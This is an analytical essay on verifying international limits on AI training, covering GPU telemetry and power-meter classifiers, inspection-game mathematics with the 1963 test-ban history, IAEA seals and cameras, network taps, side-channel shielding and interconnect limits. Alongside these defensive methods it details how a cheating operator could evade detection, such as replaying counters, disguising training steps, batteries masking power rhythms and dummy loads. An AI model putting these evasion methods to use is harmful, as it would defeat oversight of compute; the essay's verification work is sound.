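A simpler record could show that a chip was training, but not which model. Recent Nvidia chips already measure things like power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. They used the readings to build a classifier, a program that sorts work into training and everything else, and it was right 98.2 percent of the time.

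The researchers then tried to fool the classifier with 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. In one attack, the cheater had a copy of the classifier, trained only while the copy estimated the chance of training at below 30 percent, and otherwise switched to other work. Attacks by someone who knew how the classifier worked initially evaded it up to 94 percent of the time. After the researchers trained the classifier on some of these attacks, it caught 43 to 87 percent of the others.

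The classifier did best on jobs that used several chips. It caught at least 99.6 percent of these, however the cheater disguised them. Such jobs matter more for an agreement on large runs, but the tests used at most eight chips. False alarms could also be a problem. The classifier mistook about 3 percent of other work for training, so at a compliant site with 100,000 chips doing inference, it might wrongly flag 3,000 at any moment. Inspectors would have to look for large groups of chips that stayed flagged for days.

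All this depends on the readings being genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that the operator's software reads the counters, so the operator could replay readings from a permitted job while training something else. Rahman and Tajdari agree that their method needs hardware that protects and signs the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signals that don't depend on trusted counters, such as how long a chip takes to respond to test calculations. Those tests can show that a chip is busy now, but not what it did last week.

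Inspectors could avoid false readings by measuring the electric current from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp used this method to identify training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, and the disguises they tested slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) compared the current with recordings of permitted work and detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. But if those recordings included a little training, the method could miss a hidden run without warning. Each study used a single chip.

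Inspectors could catch a run that had already stopped only if someone had stored the results. One yes-or-no result a minute for 100 days would take only 18 kilobytes, so a chip could keep the results beside the hashes. Such a record could show that 10,000 chips at an inference-only site had spent three months training. Where training was legal up to a limit, inspectors would still need the fingerprints and transcripts to tell which runs the chips had worked on.

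### What today's chips can record

No chip on sale today keeps the record that Shavit describes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes the idea as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Nvidia's H100 has some of the necessary parts, including secret keys built in at the factory and a check that its firmware comes from Nvidia. It also counts operations and data traffic, but Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, not to resist an owner who wants to cheat.

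The same paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips with built-in controls of this kind, and another four years to get enough of them into use. If work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, the chips would become widespread sometime between late 2031 and early 2034.

Adding equipment to existing chips might be quicker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and can save snapshots of its memory, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. It estimated in 2024 that one version could be ready for installation in less than two years. Inspectors would then have to make sure that operators fitted it to millions of chips. Any run that finished before the installation would have left no snapshots.

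## How often to inspect at random: the odds of detection and the time a cheater loses

Until chips keep such records, inspectors may well find nothing when they visit a cheater's data center, so the parties to an agreement would have to decide how many visits are enough. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on that number for a ban on nuclear tests.

### Three inspections a year or seven

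Seismographs could detect an underground nuclear explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors each year. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections and the United States suggested 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send "NATO spies," but accepted the idea of inspections again a year later.

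By then the United States had lowered its demand from 12–20 inspections to 8–10, according to Kennedy (1963), *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*. In the letter, Kennedy also tried to correct Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's belief that an American negotiator had hinted at two to four. Khrushchev replied that inspection was not really necessary and that accepting two or three was already a concession. By February 1963, the United States was asking for seven.

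*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements, calls each number a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept. The history supports this, since even Kennedy's officials disagreed among themselves about how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Suppose seismographs left 50 unexplained tremors a year, one of them a bomb test, and inspectors chose at random which to investigate. They would have a 6 percent chance of finding the test with three inspections, 14 percent with seven and 40 percent with 20. Better seismographs could have explained more of the tremors, but governments would still have had to decide how much risk of missing a test to accept.

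The two sides also disagreed about what to negotiate first. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) reproduces a joint letter that Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev in April 1963. They wanted to settle how inspections would work before agreeing on a number, while Khrushchev wanted to fix the number first and leave the details for later. Kennedy and Macmillan also raised the idea of a quota covering several years. A newspaper report from that month, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the Western offer at 30 inspections over seven years.

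Khrushchev withdrew the offer of two or three inspections in July, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and this ban needed no inspectors.

Inspectors who visit data centers at random have only a list of sites to work from. They have no equivalent of the tremor that test-ban inspectors would have had to investigate, so they need to choose their dates well.

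### A small inspection game

Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied an inspector who can make only a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of events, such as tremors that might be banned nuclear tests. This is an *inspection game*, a model in which an inspector chooses when to visit, an operator chooses when to cheat, and each tries to outguess the other. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe it as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. Dresher's inspector has to catch the operator in the act, so the game is a good model of a training run that leaves no evidence once it stops.

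von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, includes a version small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the game lasts two months and the inspector has one visit. The operator can cheat in one of the months. It scores 1 if it cheats in a month without a visit, −1 if the inspector catches it, and 0 if it obeys throughout. It also sees the visit when it happens.

A fixed date is useless here. If the operator knows that the visit will come in the first month, it cheats in the second, and the other way round, so it always scores 1. Now suppose the inspector visits in the first month with probability p and otherwise in the second. An operator that cheats in the first month scores on average

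(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

An operator that waits can cheat safely in the second month if the visit has already happened. If it hasn't, the operator knows the inspector is coming and obeys. Its average score is therefore p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

The inspector wants to make the better of these two options as bad as possible, which happens when they are equal:

1 − 2p = p, so p = 1/3

The operator now averages 1/3 whichever it chooses, compared with 1 under a fixed date. The visit is twice as likely to come in the second month because, after an early visit, the operator knows the remaining time is safe.

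The same reasoning works for n months and m visits. If the penalty for getting caught is b times the gain from cheating, and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m months out of n, the operator's average score is

C(n − 1, m) ÷ [C(n, 0)bᵐ + C(n, 1)bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m)]

For a year of 12 months with b = 1, the operator's average score is 0.55 against three visits and 0.10 against seven. In this game, the four inspections in dispute in 1963 would therefore have removed about four-fifths of the reward for cheating. A heavier penalty can lower the score as much as extra visits do. With three visits and a penalty ten times the gain, the score falls to 0.05. It stays above zero as long as there are fewer visits than months, because an operator who waits may see the inspector run out of visits.

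This is also a reason to prefer a quota that covers several years. Suppose an operator wants to cheat once in two years, each divided into two half-years, and b is again 1. If the inspector is allowed one visit per year, the operator averages 0.50. If the inspector can make two visits at any time in the two years, the operator averages 0.27. Under the yearly quota, a visit in the first half of a year leaves the second half without an inspection. An AI agreement could easily adopt the two-year quota without adding visits.

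Michael Maschler added another improvement in 1966. In his version, discovering a violation is bad for both sides because it means the agreement has failed. The inspector also commits to announced odds of a visit, but keeps the date secret. According to von Stengel, the operator then obeys for as long as any visits remain. In the two-month game, it would cheat only if the visit came in the first month, which happens one time in three. At those odds, the operator does equally well by cheating at once or waiting, but a slightly higher chance of an early visit would make waiting better. Avenhaus and Krieger point out in *Inspection Games over Time* (2020) that an inspectorate can make such an announcement credibly, whereas an operator that plans to cheat can hardly announce its strategy.

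### When a regular schedule is just as good

The best schedule changes if cheating leaves lasting traces. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (Diamond, 1982) assumes that the next visit always discovers an earlier violation, so only the delay before detection matters. The operator can't see the visits and starts cheating at whatever moment will keep the violation hidden longest. The paper looks for the schedule that minimizes the average detection time in this worst case.

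If an inspector makes one hidden visit a year, followed by a thorough inspection at the end of the year, the best plan is to choose the visit date at random from roughly the first 63 percent of the year. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, explain why the date must be random. If the operator always started cheating on a certain day, the inspector would visit just afterward. The operator would then do better to start just after that visit, so neither could settle on a date.

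But operators notice when inspectors walk into a data center. Avenhaus and Krieger describe a model by Avenhaus and Canty in which the operator sees each visit and both sides make their decisions as the year goes on. If inspectors make no errors, the best plan is to space the visits evenly. The operator can start cheating right after any visit, so no gap should be longer than the others. The table applies the two models' formulas to a year with a thorough inspection at the end.

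| Visits during the year | Average detection time if the operator can't see them | Average detection time if it can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 days | 183 days |
| 2 | 78 days | 122 days |
| 3 | 55 days | 91 days |
| 12 | 15 days | 28 days |

When there are many inspections, keeping the operator from knowing when they happen nearly halves the detection time. Inspectors can't hide an in-person visit, but they might be able to read a remote sensor without the operator knowing when.

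These figures depend on inspectors recognizing the evidence. If they had only a 10 percent chance of recognizing it during a single hidden visit, the average detection time would rise from 134 to 330 days. False alarms matter much less. In Rothenstein and Zamir's model, the operator learns from a false alarm that the only visit is over and can start cheating at once, but even a 10 percent chance of a false alarm adds only about three days.

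### A fixed monthly visit or a random one

Random dates are therefore most useful when evidence disappears quickly. For example, a covert run of 10²⁴ operations on 10,000 chips lasts 2.9 days. Suppose one inspectorate visits on the same day every month, while another draws lots every morning with a 1 in 30 chance of a visit, so both make about the same number of visits. Suppose also that the operator starts its run just after a visit and that inspectors always recognize any evidence that remains.

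| How long evidence lasts after the run stops | Caught by fixed monthly visits | Caught by random visits |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, but inspectors arrive without warning | Never | 9 percent |
| 15 days | Never | 45 percent |
| 60 days | Always | 88 percent |

When evidence lasts a long time, the fixed schedule is better, because random visits sometimes leave long gaps. There is about a 5 percent chance that no inspector will come for 90 days. The inspectorate could avoid this by choosing dates at random but limiting the gap between visits to, say, 60 days.

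The 9 percent in the first row applies only if inspectors give no notice. An operator needs about half an hour to save its run and start a permitted job, so with two hours' notice the figure drops to zero, even if the inspection date was unpredictable.

With a daily lottery, an operator can never be sure that inspectors won't come the next day. If inspectors instead made one visit on a random day of each calendar month, an operator visited on the third would know that it was safe until the end of the month. The lottery's drawback is an uneven workload. One site could easily receive anywhere from six to 18 visits in a year, although the total across many sites would vary proportionally less.

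### A 100-day run under repeated visits

A longer run will probably meet several visits. Suppose the run needs 100 days of computing, a visit begins every 30 days on average, and each one makes the operator pause for four days. The operator loses 4 days in every 30, so

calendar days = 100 ÷ (1 − 4/30) ≈ 115

In 115 days it meets an average of 3.8 visits. If each has a 10 percent chance of finding evidence, the chance that at least one succeeds is

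1 − 0.9³·⁸ ≈ 33 percent

The operator thus finishes about two weeks late and has a two-in-three chance of going undetected. The next table varies the three assumptions one at a time.

| Visit every | Pause per visit | Chance of discovery per visit | Run takes | Chance of discovery during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4 days | 10 percent | 115 days | 33 percent |
| 90 days | 4 days | 10 percent | 105 days | 12 percent |
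| 14 days | 4 days | 10 percent | 140 days | 65 percent |
| 7 days | 4 days | 10 percent | 233 days | 97 percent |
| 30 days | 1 day | 10 percent | 103 days | 30 percent |
| 30 days | 10 days | 10 percent | 150 days | 41 percent |
| 30 days | 4 days | 1 percent | 115 days | 4 percent |
| 30 days | 4 days | 50 percent | 115 days | 93 percent |

The chance of catching the run depends mostly on how often inspectors visit and how likely each visit is to find something. Three visits with a 10 percent chance each will catch a cheater 27 percent of the time, while seven visits with a 1 percent chance each will do so only 7 percent of the time. Kennedy and Macmillan were therefore right to want the procedures settled before the number of visits. An agreement can set how often inspectors visit, but nobody knows how likely each visit is to succeed. The 10 percent figure is only an assumption, since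 no one has tested inspectors against a hidden training run.

The calculation also assumes that each visit has an independent chance of success. This is reasonable if discovery depends on luck, such as an employee forgetting to delete a file or deciding to talk. But if inspectors found nothing because the operator had encrypted its records well, they will probably fail for the same reason next month. In the worst case, either every visit would succeed or none would, so four visits are no better than one and the chance of detection stays at 10 percent. The true figure for the first row is likely to be between 10 and 33 percent.

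Discovery may also come too late. If other governments need 30 days to respond, only visits in the first 85 days help, and the chance of a useful discovery falls from one in three to about one in four.

If each visit has a 10 percent chance of catching the operator, inspectors would need about 22 visits to have a 90 percent chance overall. With four-day pauses, they would have to begin a visit every eight or nine days. They would then be at the site nearly half the time, so it would make more sense to stay there permanently.

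All these figures are for visits to the site where the run is taking place. If inspectors made 12 visits a year in total, spread at random over 50 sites, they would have only about a 6 percent chance of visiting that site during a 100-day run.

### What notice changes and what length changes

Without a freeze on changing jobs, the notice period hardly affects how much time the operator loses. The operator keeps training until half an hour before the inspectors reach the machines, stays paused while they are there, and needs about an hour to restart. It therefore loses about 73.5 hours to a three-day visit, whether the notice was two hours or five days, and 337.5 hours to a two-week visit.

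The length of notice affects what the operator can hide. Two hours' notice is enough to swap one job for another, and five days' notice might be enough to remove all the chips from a small building. In the calculation above, shorter notice raises the chance of discovery per visit, and a longer stay lengthens the pause. If a freeze started with the notice, the waiting time would count toward the pause, so the operator would lose four days to a three-day visit with a day's notice.

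Inspectors with a limited number of days at a site could make a few long visits or many short ones. A four-day visit every 30 days and a one-day visit every 7.5 days take up the same share of the operator's time, so the run takes about 115 days either way, not counting the extra restarts that more frequent visits cause. But the shorter visits give inspectors about 15 chances to find something instead of four. Short visits are better if each has more than a 2.6 percent chance of success, roughly a quarter of the chance assumed for a four-day visit. That seems likely if inspectors mainly collect records and talk to staff, but not if they need several days to examine chips.

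### Are inspections worth having as a tax?

Inspections force a cheater to lose time even if they never catch anyone, and that delay alone arguably makes them worthwhile. In the main example, the cheater loses 15 days on a 100-day run. An operator could still finish on time by using about 15 percent more chips. For a run on 100,000 chips, the extra chips would cost about $770 million at the $50,000 per installed chip that Rahman's prices imply.

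That is a lot of money, but a cheater has several ways to avoid most of that loss. If it has access to a second cluster, it can move the run there. Moving takes about four hours each way over a 10-gigabit line, so it loses about one day instead of 15. An operator with its run spread over four buildings could keep three working during each visit and finish about three days late.

The operator can also avoid nearly all of the lost time without moving the run. A declared site normally has some permitted work to do, and the operator can save it for the inspectors' visits. If the site would have spent 4 days in every 30 on that work anyway, the covert run loses only the time needed for restarts, a few hours in all. The permitted work has to be able to wait for an unpredictable date, and a company's internal research can wait more easily than customers' requests. An operator with less permitted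 work would avoid only part of the loss.

Honest operators may lose more computing time than a cheater does. If the rules stopped all work at a site during each four-day visit, 50 sites with 100,000 chips each would lose as much computing time as if about 670,000 of their five million chips were switched off permanently. These stoppages would delay one hidden run by two weeks. They would also do little to discourage cheating, because a company would face the same delays whether it obeyed or not.

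Inspectors should therefore let declared jobs continue while they work, just as nuclear inspectors can measure the gas in a pipe without opening it. An honest operator would then lose little more than staff time and the use of any chips inspectors removed for testing, while a cheater would still have to stop or disguise its run. Baker's cost estimate allows for some interruptions to data centers, but monthly shutdowns of whole sites would be a much heavier burden.

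Slowing cheaters down is therefore a weak reason to set up inspections. A two-week delay might matter in a close race, and a longer run gives informants and intelligence agencies slightly more time to detect it. But the operators best able to hide a large run are also likely to have other sites and plenty of permitted work, so they would lose the least.

### How many inspectors would this take?

The IAEA's nuclear inspections give a rough guide to how many days a year an inspector can spend on site. In 2023, its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 locations and spent more than 14,000 days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If the agency still had about 280 inspectors, as it did in 2021, each averaged around 50 days in the field. Travel, preparation, analysis and leave took up the rest of their time.

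The table assumes that AI inspectors would also manage 50 days each, that ten would go on every visit, and that there would be 50 large data centers to inspect.

| Schedule for each site | Visits a year | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Four days, every 90 days | About 200 | About 160 |
| Four days, every 30 days | About 610 | About 490 |
| One day, every 30 days | About 610 | About 120 |
| One day, every 7.5 days | About 2,430 | About 490 |

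The last row is probably too low, because inspectors who make four times as many trips spend more of the year traveling. Larger teams would raise all the figures. With teams of 30, the size Tucker's workshop imagined for a chemical weapons challenge inspection, the monthly four-day schedule would need about 1,460 inspectors.

Short-notice visits would be harder to organize than most of the IAEA's work. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, only 183 of the agency's 3,011 field verifications that year were visits under its wider rights of access, with at most a day's notice. To arrive within two hours, an AI inspectorate would have to keep teams near the data centers all year.

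Governments that spend billions of dollars on a single data center could meet any of these numbers, but states have not funded existing inspectorates generously. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) reports a rising workload and continuing budget constraints. Inspecting 50 data centers on the monthly four-day schedule would take more inspectors than the agency had in 2021 for all the world's declared nuclear facilities.

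## Seals, cameras, meters and wiring limits between visits

An inspectorate that can't keep people at every site can leave instruments there instead, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. The IAEA's seals, cameras and sensors record what happens between visits. The agency calls an unbroken record of this kind *continuity of knowledge*.

### How the IAEA watches a plant

The simplest of these instruments is a metal seal, a small cap that encloses the ends of a wire. Inspectors pass the wire through the latch of a container or cabinet, so nobody can open it without cutting the wire or forcing the cap. Before issuing a seal, the IAEA photographs the random scratches inside the cap. Inspectors take the seal back to headquarters after use and compare the scratches with the photograph, which makes it very hard to replace a broken seal with a copy. An electronic seal suits doors that staff sometimes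 need to open, because it sends pulses of light around a loop of optical fiber and stores the time of every opening and closing.

The agency also has more than a thousand cameras in sealed housings. They take pictures often enough that nobody could move the monitored object between shots, and a digital signature on each picture exposes later changes. Unattended monitors measure radiation, weight, or the enrichment of gas in a pipe. Some of this equipment sends encrypted data to the IAEA, and the rest stores it until inspectors come. With remote transmission, the agency can learn that someone has opened a door within a day, instead of at the next monthly visit.

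All this equipment is tamper-evident, but it can't stop a government that is willing to remove it openly.

### What Iran's missing cameras cost

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, IAEA cameras watched the workshops where Iran made centrifuge parts. In February 2021, Iran left the cameras running but began storing the recordings instead of sharing them. It said it would hand them over only if the United States lifted sanctions. In June 2022, the IAEA's board criticized Iran over uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran removed 27 cameras and other monitoring equipment. About 40 cameras stayed in place under Iran's older safeguards agreement.

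Inspectors could still check the declared uranium stock by visiting the enrichment plants and weighing the material there. But they lost track of new centrifuges, whose parts are small and easy to store anywhere. If inspectors returned and counted 5,000 machines, they couldn't tell whether the workshops had made 5,000 or 6,000. Iran's production records might help, but no outsider was watching the workshops when staff wrote them. Even the stored recordings wouldn't cover the months after June 2022. The IAEA eventually concluded that it could not restore continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production.

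A one-night gap in a data center's record could be enough to hide a violation, because 100,000 chips could reach the limit in MIRI's draft treaty in that time. Inspectors would have nothing to recount afterward. An agreement could require two independent meters at each large site and make the operator stop work if both failed. Because training runs are easy to pause, honest developers would lose only the time of the outage and about an hour for the restart. Operators of sites that serve customers would find the rule much harder to accept.

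### The rhythm of training

A data center's total electricity use shows only how busy the site is, but a sealed meter on the main power cable could also detect a rhythm that distinguishes training from inference. In conventional training, all the chips calculate together, then exchange results. Power falls by about 30 percent during the exchange, and in published measurements the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Inference requests arrive irregularly, so their power use normally has no such cycle.

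In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a way to find this beat in simulated readings, since they had none from a real facility. The beat drifts because one slow chip delays all the others. Their program therefore cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, finds the strong frequencies in each, and looks for one that shifts only slightly from piece to piece. At a setting that gave false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute periods, it caught at least 96 percent of the periods with undisguised training. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent when the beat was steady but only 23 percent when it drifted by 0.4 cycles a second.

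The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32 percent. The 15-minute readings that utilities use for billing would be useless for this purpose.

Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight disguises. Adding random pauses between training steps hid at most 24 percent of the five-minute periods, and doing so made training take 2.6 times as long. The best disguise greatly varied the amount of work in each step and hid 73 percent of the periods. But a run covers thousands of periods, and by combining a day's readings the program caught 87 percent of the runs that used this disguise, with about a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm. Longer monitoring would have caught almost none of the remaining runs. In a test with a very small model, this disguise also increased the computation needed to get the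 same result by 93 percent, so a 100-day run would take 193 days.

The largest runs may have a slower beat than the program can find, because it searches only between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. Each training step on Meta's 98,000-chip cluster took about 20 seconds, so if its power use followed the same pattern, the beat would be about 0.05 cycles a second. Inspectors could search for slower beats by using longer pieces, though the study didn't test this. Some permitted work also has a beat, such as a large batch of non-urgent inference jobs, so detecting one is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a violation.

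Sensors closer to the chip pick up more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp found that training stands out mainly when the chip updates the model's parameters, which causes a brief, deep dip in current. Their classifier did poorly when training was disguised by scattering small updates among a lot of inference. A rule designed to detect the dip solved most of that problem.

| Study | What it measured | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise |
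|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 98.2 percent accuracy | 43 percent caught |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip | 97 percent accuracy | 48 to 88 percent caught, or at least 98 percent with the extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current into one chip, compared with recordings of permitted work | At least 99.9 percent caught | At least 99.9 percent caught |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use of a whole site | At least 96 percent of five-minute periods caught | 27 percent of periods caught, or 87 percent of runs within a day |

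The method in the third row looks best, but Kimpson found that it could completely miss one kind of hidden run if about half an hour of recordings included as little as 90 seconds of training. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips were doing during the recordings.

Putting a probe on every chip would also take far more equipment than one meter per building, and the readings could reveal secrets. Researchers have used similar signals to reconstruct a model's design and weights. A host would probably accept a slow meter on the main cable more readily.

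### How much hidden work fits under the meter

If an agreement allows some training, inspectors also need to know how much took place. Total electricity use is a poor measure of the amount of training, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). The energy a chip needs for an operation depends on the numbers it multiplies, their format and the chip's voltage. On Nvidia's A100, the same kind of operation used anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

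A cheater can exploit this range by declaring a job that might be expensive, running it cheaply, and spending the saved energy on covert work. The most that energy alone would allow is

hidden operations = [declared operations × (highest cost − lowest cost) + uncertainty about idle power] ÷ lowest cost of a hidden operation

Suppose the declared job uses 42 percent of a chip's capacity and each hidden operation uses 0.51 picojoules. The first part gives 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or 0.90 of the chip's capacity, and uncertainty about idle power adds 0.26. The total is 1.16 times the chip's full capacity for declared work. It can exceed 1 because the hidden job can use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast. No actual job is likely to reach this worst case. In an experiment, the researchers hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity without exceeding the energy allowed for the declared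 job.

Inspectors could lower the worst case to 5.9 percent of peak capacity if they repeated the declared work on their own chips, knew how fast the operator's chips were running, and assumed that the hidden job resembled two measured examples. Nobody yet has a reliable way to check the chips' speed from outside. At a site with 100,000 chips, that capacity would still be enough for 10²⁴ operations in about two days.

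### When power drops after a notice

With a continuous power record, an operator gains much less from pausing a run. At a site that may only do inference, the meter could have recorded the regular power swings of a covert training run weeks before notice of an inspection, and stopping the run wouldn't erase those readings. A pause is more useful where the agreement allows some training, since the same swings wouldn't by themselves show a violation.

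At such a site, the timing of a stop can be evidence. A fault may stop an honest run just after a notice, but large clusters usually restart within about ten minutes. If a beat disappears after the notice and returns at the same rate once the inspectors have left, a fault is unlikely to be the cause. The operator might still have lent the machines to another job, as Reflection did for 41 hours, so one long stop shouldn't be treated as conclusive. The operator should, however, have to explain the stop and show the schedule it made beforehand.

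Repeated stops after announced visits would be stronger evidence than a single stop, and inspectors could check for them with little effort by announcing visits and then canceling them. A cheater would have to pause the training run after each announcement or risk being caught if the visit went ahead. An honest operator's power use should not change after an announcement.

Batteries could make the beat in power use harder to detect by supplying power during each burst of calculation and recharging during each exchange. For a 10-megawatt site with dips of 30 percent lasting a third of a second, the battery would need to store only about 0.3 kilowatt-hours, but it would have to deliver megawatts. Some data centers may install such batteries anyway to protect the electricity grid. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting another meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself,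 because the battery would charge and discharge to the same beat.

A battery can't easily hide a long pause. If stopping the run cut the site's power use by half for a day, the battery would have to absorb 120 megawatt-hours. The operator would do better to run a dummy load on the same chips, such as multiplying random numbers, timed to match the training run's usual power fluctuations. The meter would then show no drop, and the operator would lose only electricity and training time. To catch this, inspectors would need evidence of what the chips were calculating.

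### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. The exchange operator Deutsche Börse already uses taps to keep records that regulators require, and communications companies use them for lawful wiretaps. In a data center, the amount of traffic between groups of chips could reveal ordinary training, in which the groups exchange large updates. The contents of the traffic could show which job produced it.

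*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that taps the cables carrying requests and answers in and out of a group of servers. Each tap calculates hashes of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectorate, while the operator keeps the traffic itself. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a closed room in its own building, where computers belonging to each side repeat the work. If both sides' computers produce the same result, they release a short verdict.

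Running a dummy load during a visit wouldn't help a cheater much under this design, since the inspectors could ask about last month's work. An operator that has lost the data fails the check. If the repeated work gives a different answer, someone has to investigate. The cause might be cheating, a software fault or a stray memory error, and the design doesn't yet have an agreed way to tell them apart. Without one, a cheater could blame any mismatch on a malfunction, and a suspicious government might assume cheating every time.

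The operator could also object that the closed room handles its models and its customers' data, so even a tiny leak could matter. The design is meant to prevent leaks by having each side's computer check the other's output and by sending data through one-way optical links. Both sides need to inspect only simple parts, such as the glass splitters that copy light from one fiber to another. Relying on such parts seems more realistic than expecting the United States and China to trust the same chip. But the design is an early draft, and it leaves open whether operators can explain all the traffic that leaves a server, much of which has nothing to do with AI models.

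It does make one good argument that the taps would be hard to defeat. A cheater has to fool every layer of monitoring each time, because inspectors need to catch only one failure. A government could reduce the inspectors' advantage by practicing in secret on a copy of the equipment.

### Connections that bypass the taps

Taps are useful only if they cover nearly all the traffic. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys ways to bypass them, including radio, sound, power cables and cooling water. In one experiment it cites, ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits a second through a 15-centimeter concrete wall. In another, vibrations carried 17 million bits a second through a steel plate.

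MIRI proposes a metal enclosure around each group of racks, with filters on the cables, jammers, and sensors that listen for hidden signals. The aim is to make the signal so weak compared with the noise that it can carry very little data:

maximum bits per second = range of frequencies × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

Limiting a radio band one billion hertz wide to 1,000 bits a second would require noise about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by much more than that factor. Some leakage is acceptable because copying a model with 70 billion parameters at 5,000 bits a second would take more than three years.

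MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1 percent of the cluster's price. For 100,000 chips at $50,000 each, that is less than $50 million. The estimate comes from three weeks of research and doesn't include installation or guards. Inspectors would also have to open some servers to look for hidden transmitters.

### Cameras and seals on racks

Cameras and seals are meant to show that nobody has moved the chips, run a cable around the meter or opened a tap. They can't show what a chip is calculating. Inspectors could seal the meters, the taps and any unused network sockets, and point cameras at the doors and aisles. MIRI suggests casting monitoring equipment in clear resin full of reflective particles. Inspectors would record the particles' random pattern and check it later, much as the IAEA does with the scratches in its metal seals.

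Single-use seals would be impractical on racks because technicians would have to open racks every day for repairs. At the fault rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 25 faults a day in chips and their memory, though some would need only a restart. An electronic seal could record each opening, and inspectors could compare those times with the camera pictures and repair orders. They should ask about any opening that has no repair order, especially one just after notice of an inspection.

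The system overview calls for continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the data center and every device they touch, which might require permanent guards. An inspectorate would make fewer visits but couldn't rely entirely on machines to monitor a site.

### Limiting the links between chips

Another approach is to build the data center so that it can't train large models efficiently. Inspectors would allow fast connections within small groups of chips but only slow ones between groups. If the limit is physical, with no fast cables or switches between the groups, inspectors can check it even when a run is paused and every chip is idle.

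The idea relies on training producing far more traffic than inference. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In training, each copy of the model would have to send about 1.3 terabytes and receive the same amount at every step. At one step every ten seconds, that is about 260 gigabytes a second in total. A group of 72 chips answering questions needs only about 1.4 megabytes a second, less than one hundred-thousandth as much.

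In a 2026 study for MIRI, researchers tested a limit on network traffic between two servers with two A100 chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation, the most demanding kind of inference they tried, peaked at 700 kilobytes a second. A limit of 1 megabyte a second therefore allowed all the inference they tried and made ordinary training impractically slow. They also tried DiLoCo, a training method in which the servers exchanged updates only once every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still caused an easily spotted burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second.

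The result is encouraging for a four-chip test, but the test left out the compression that makes distributed training harder to stop. Covenant-72B's participants compressed their updates 146-fold, to perhaps one or two gigabytes. An update that size would take 17 to 33 minutes to cross a 1-megabyte-per-second link, and the participants trained for 20 minutes between exchanges. If a central computer combined the updates, the limit might only halve the speed of such a run.

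Reinforcement learning may be a bigger problem, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge. Most of the chips in such a run generate attempts at tasks, which is inference and needs little communication. A cheating operator could keep the smaller training job inside one fast group. The operator would still have to send the changed model to the other groups, and two terabytes of parameters would take 23 days at 1 megabyte a second. But if the operator adjusted only a small set of added parameters, sending them would be much faster.

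The limit also needs an exception for occasional large transfers, because loading a permitted model onto the chips requires more than 1 megabyte a second. A cheater could pass off each new version of its model as an ordinary load. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending every model through a server that inspectors trust, which would check that the model was approved. With that check, the limit could probably make large-scale reinforcement learning much harder to hide.

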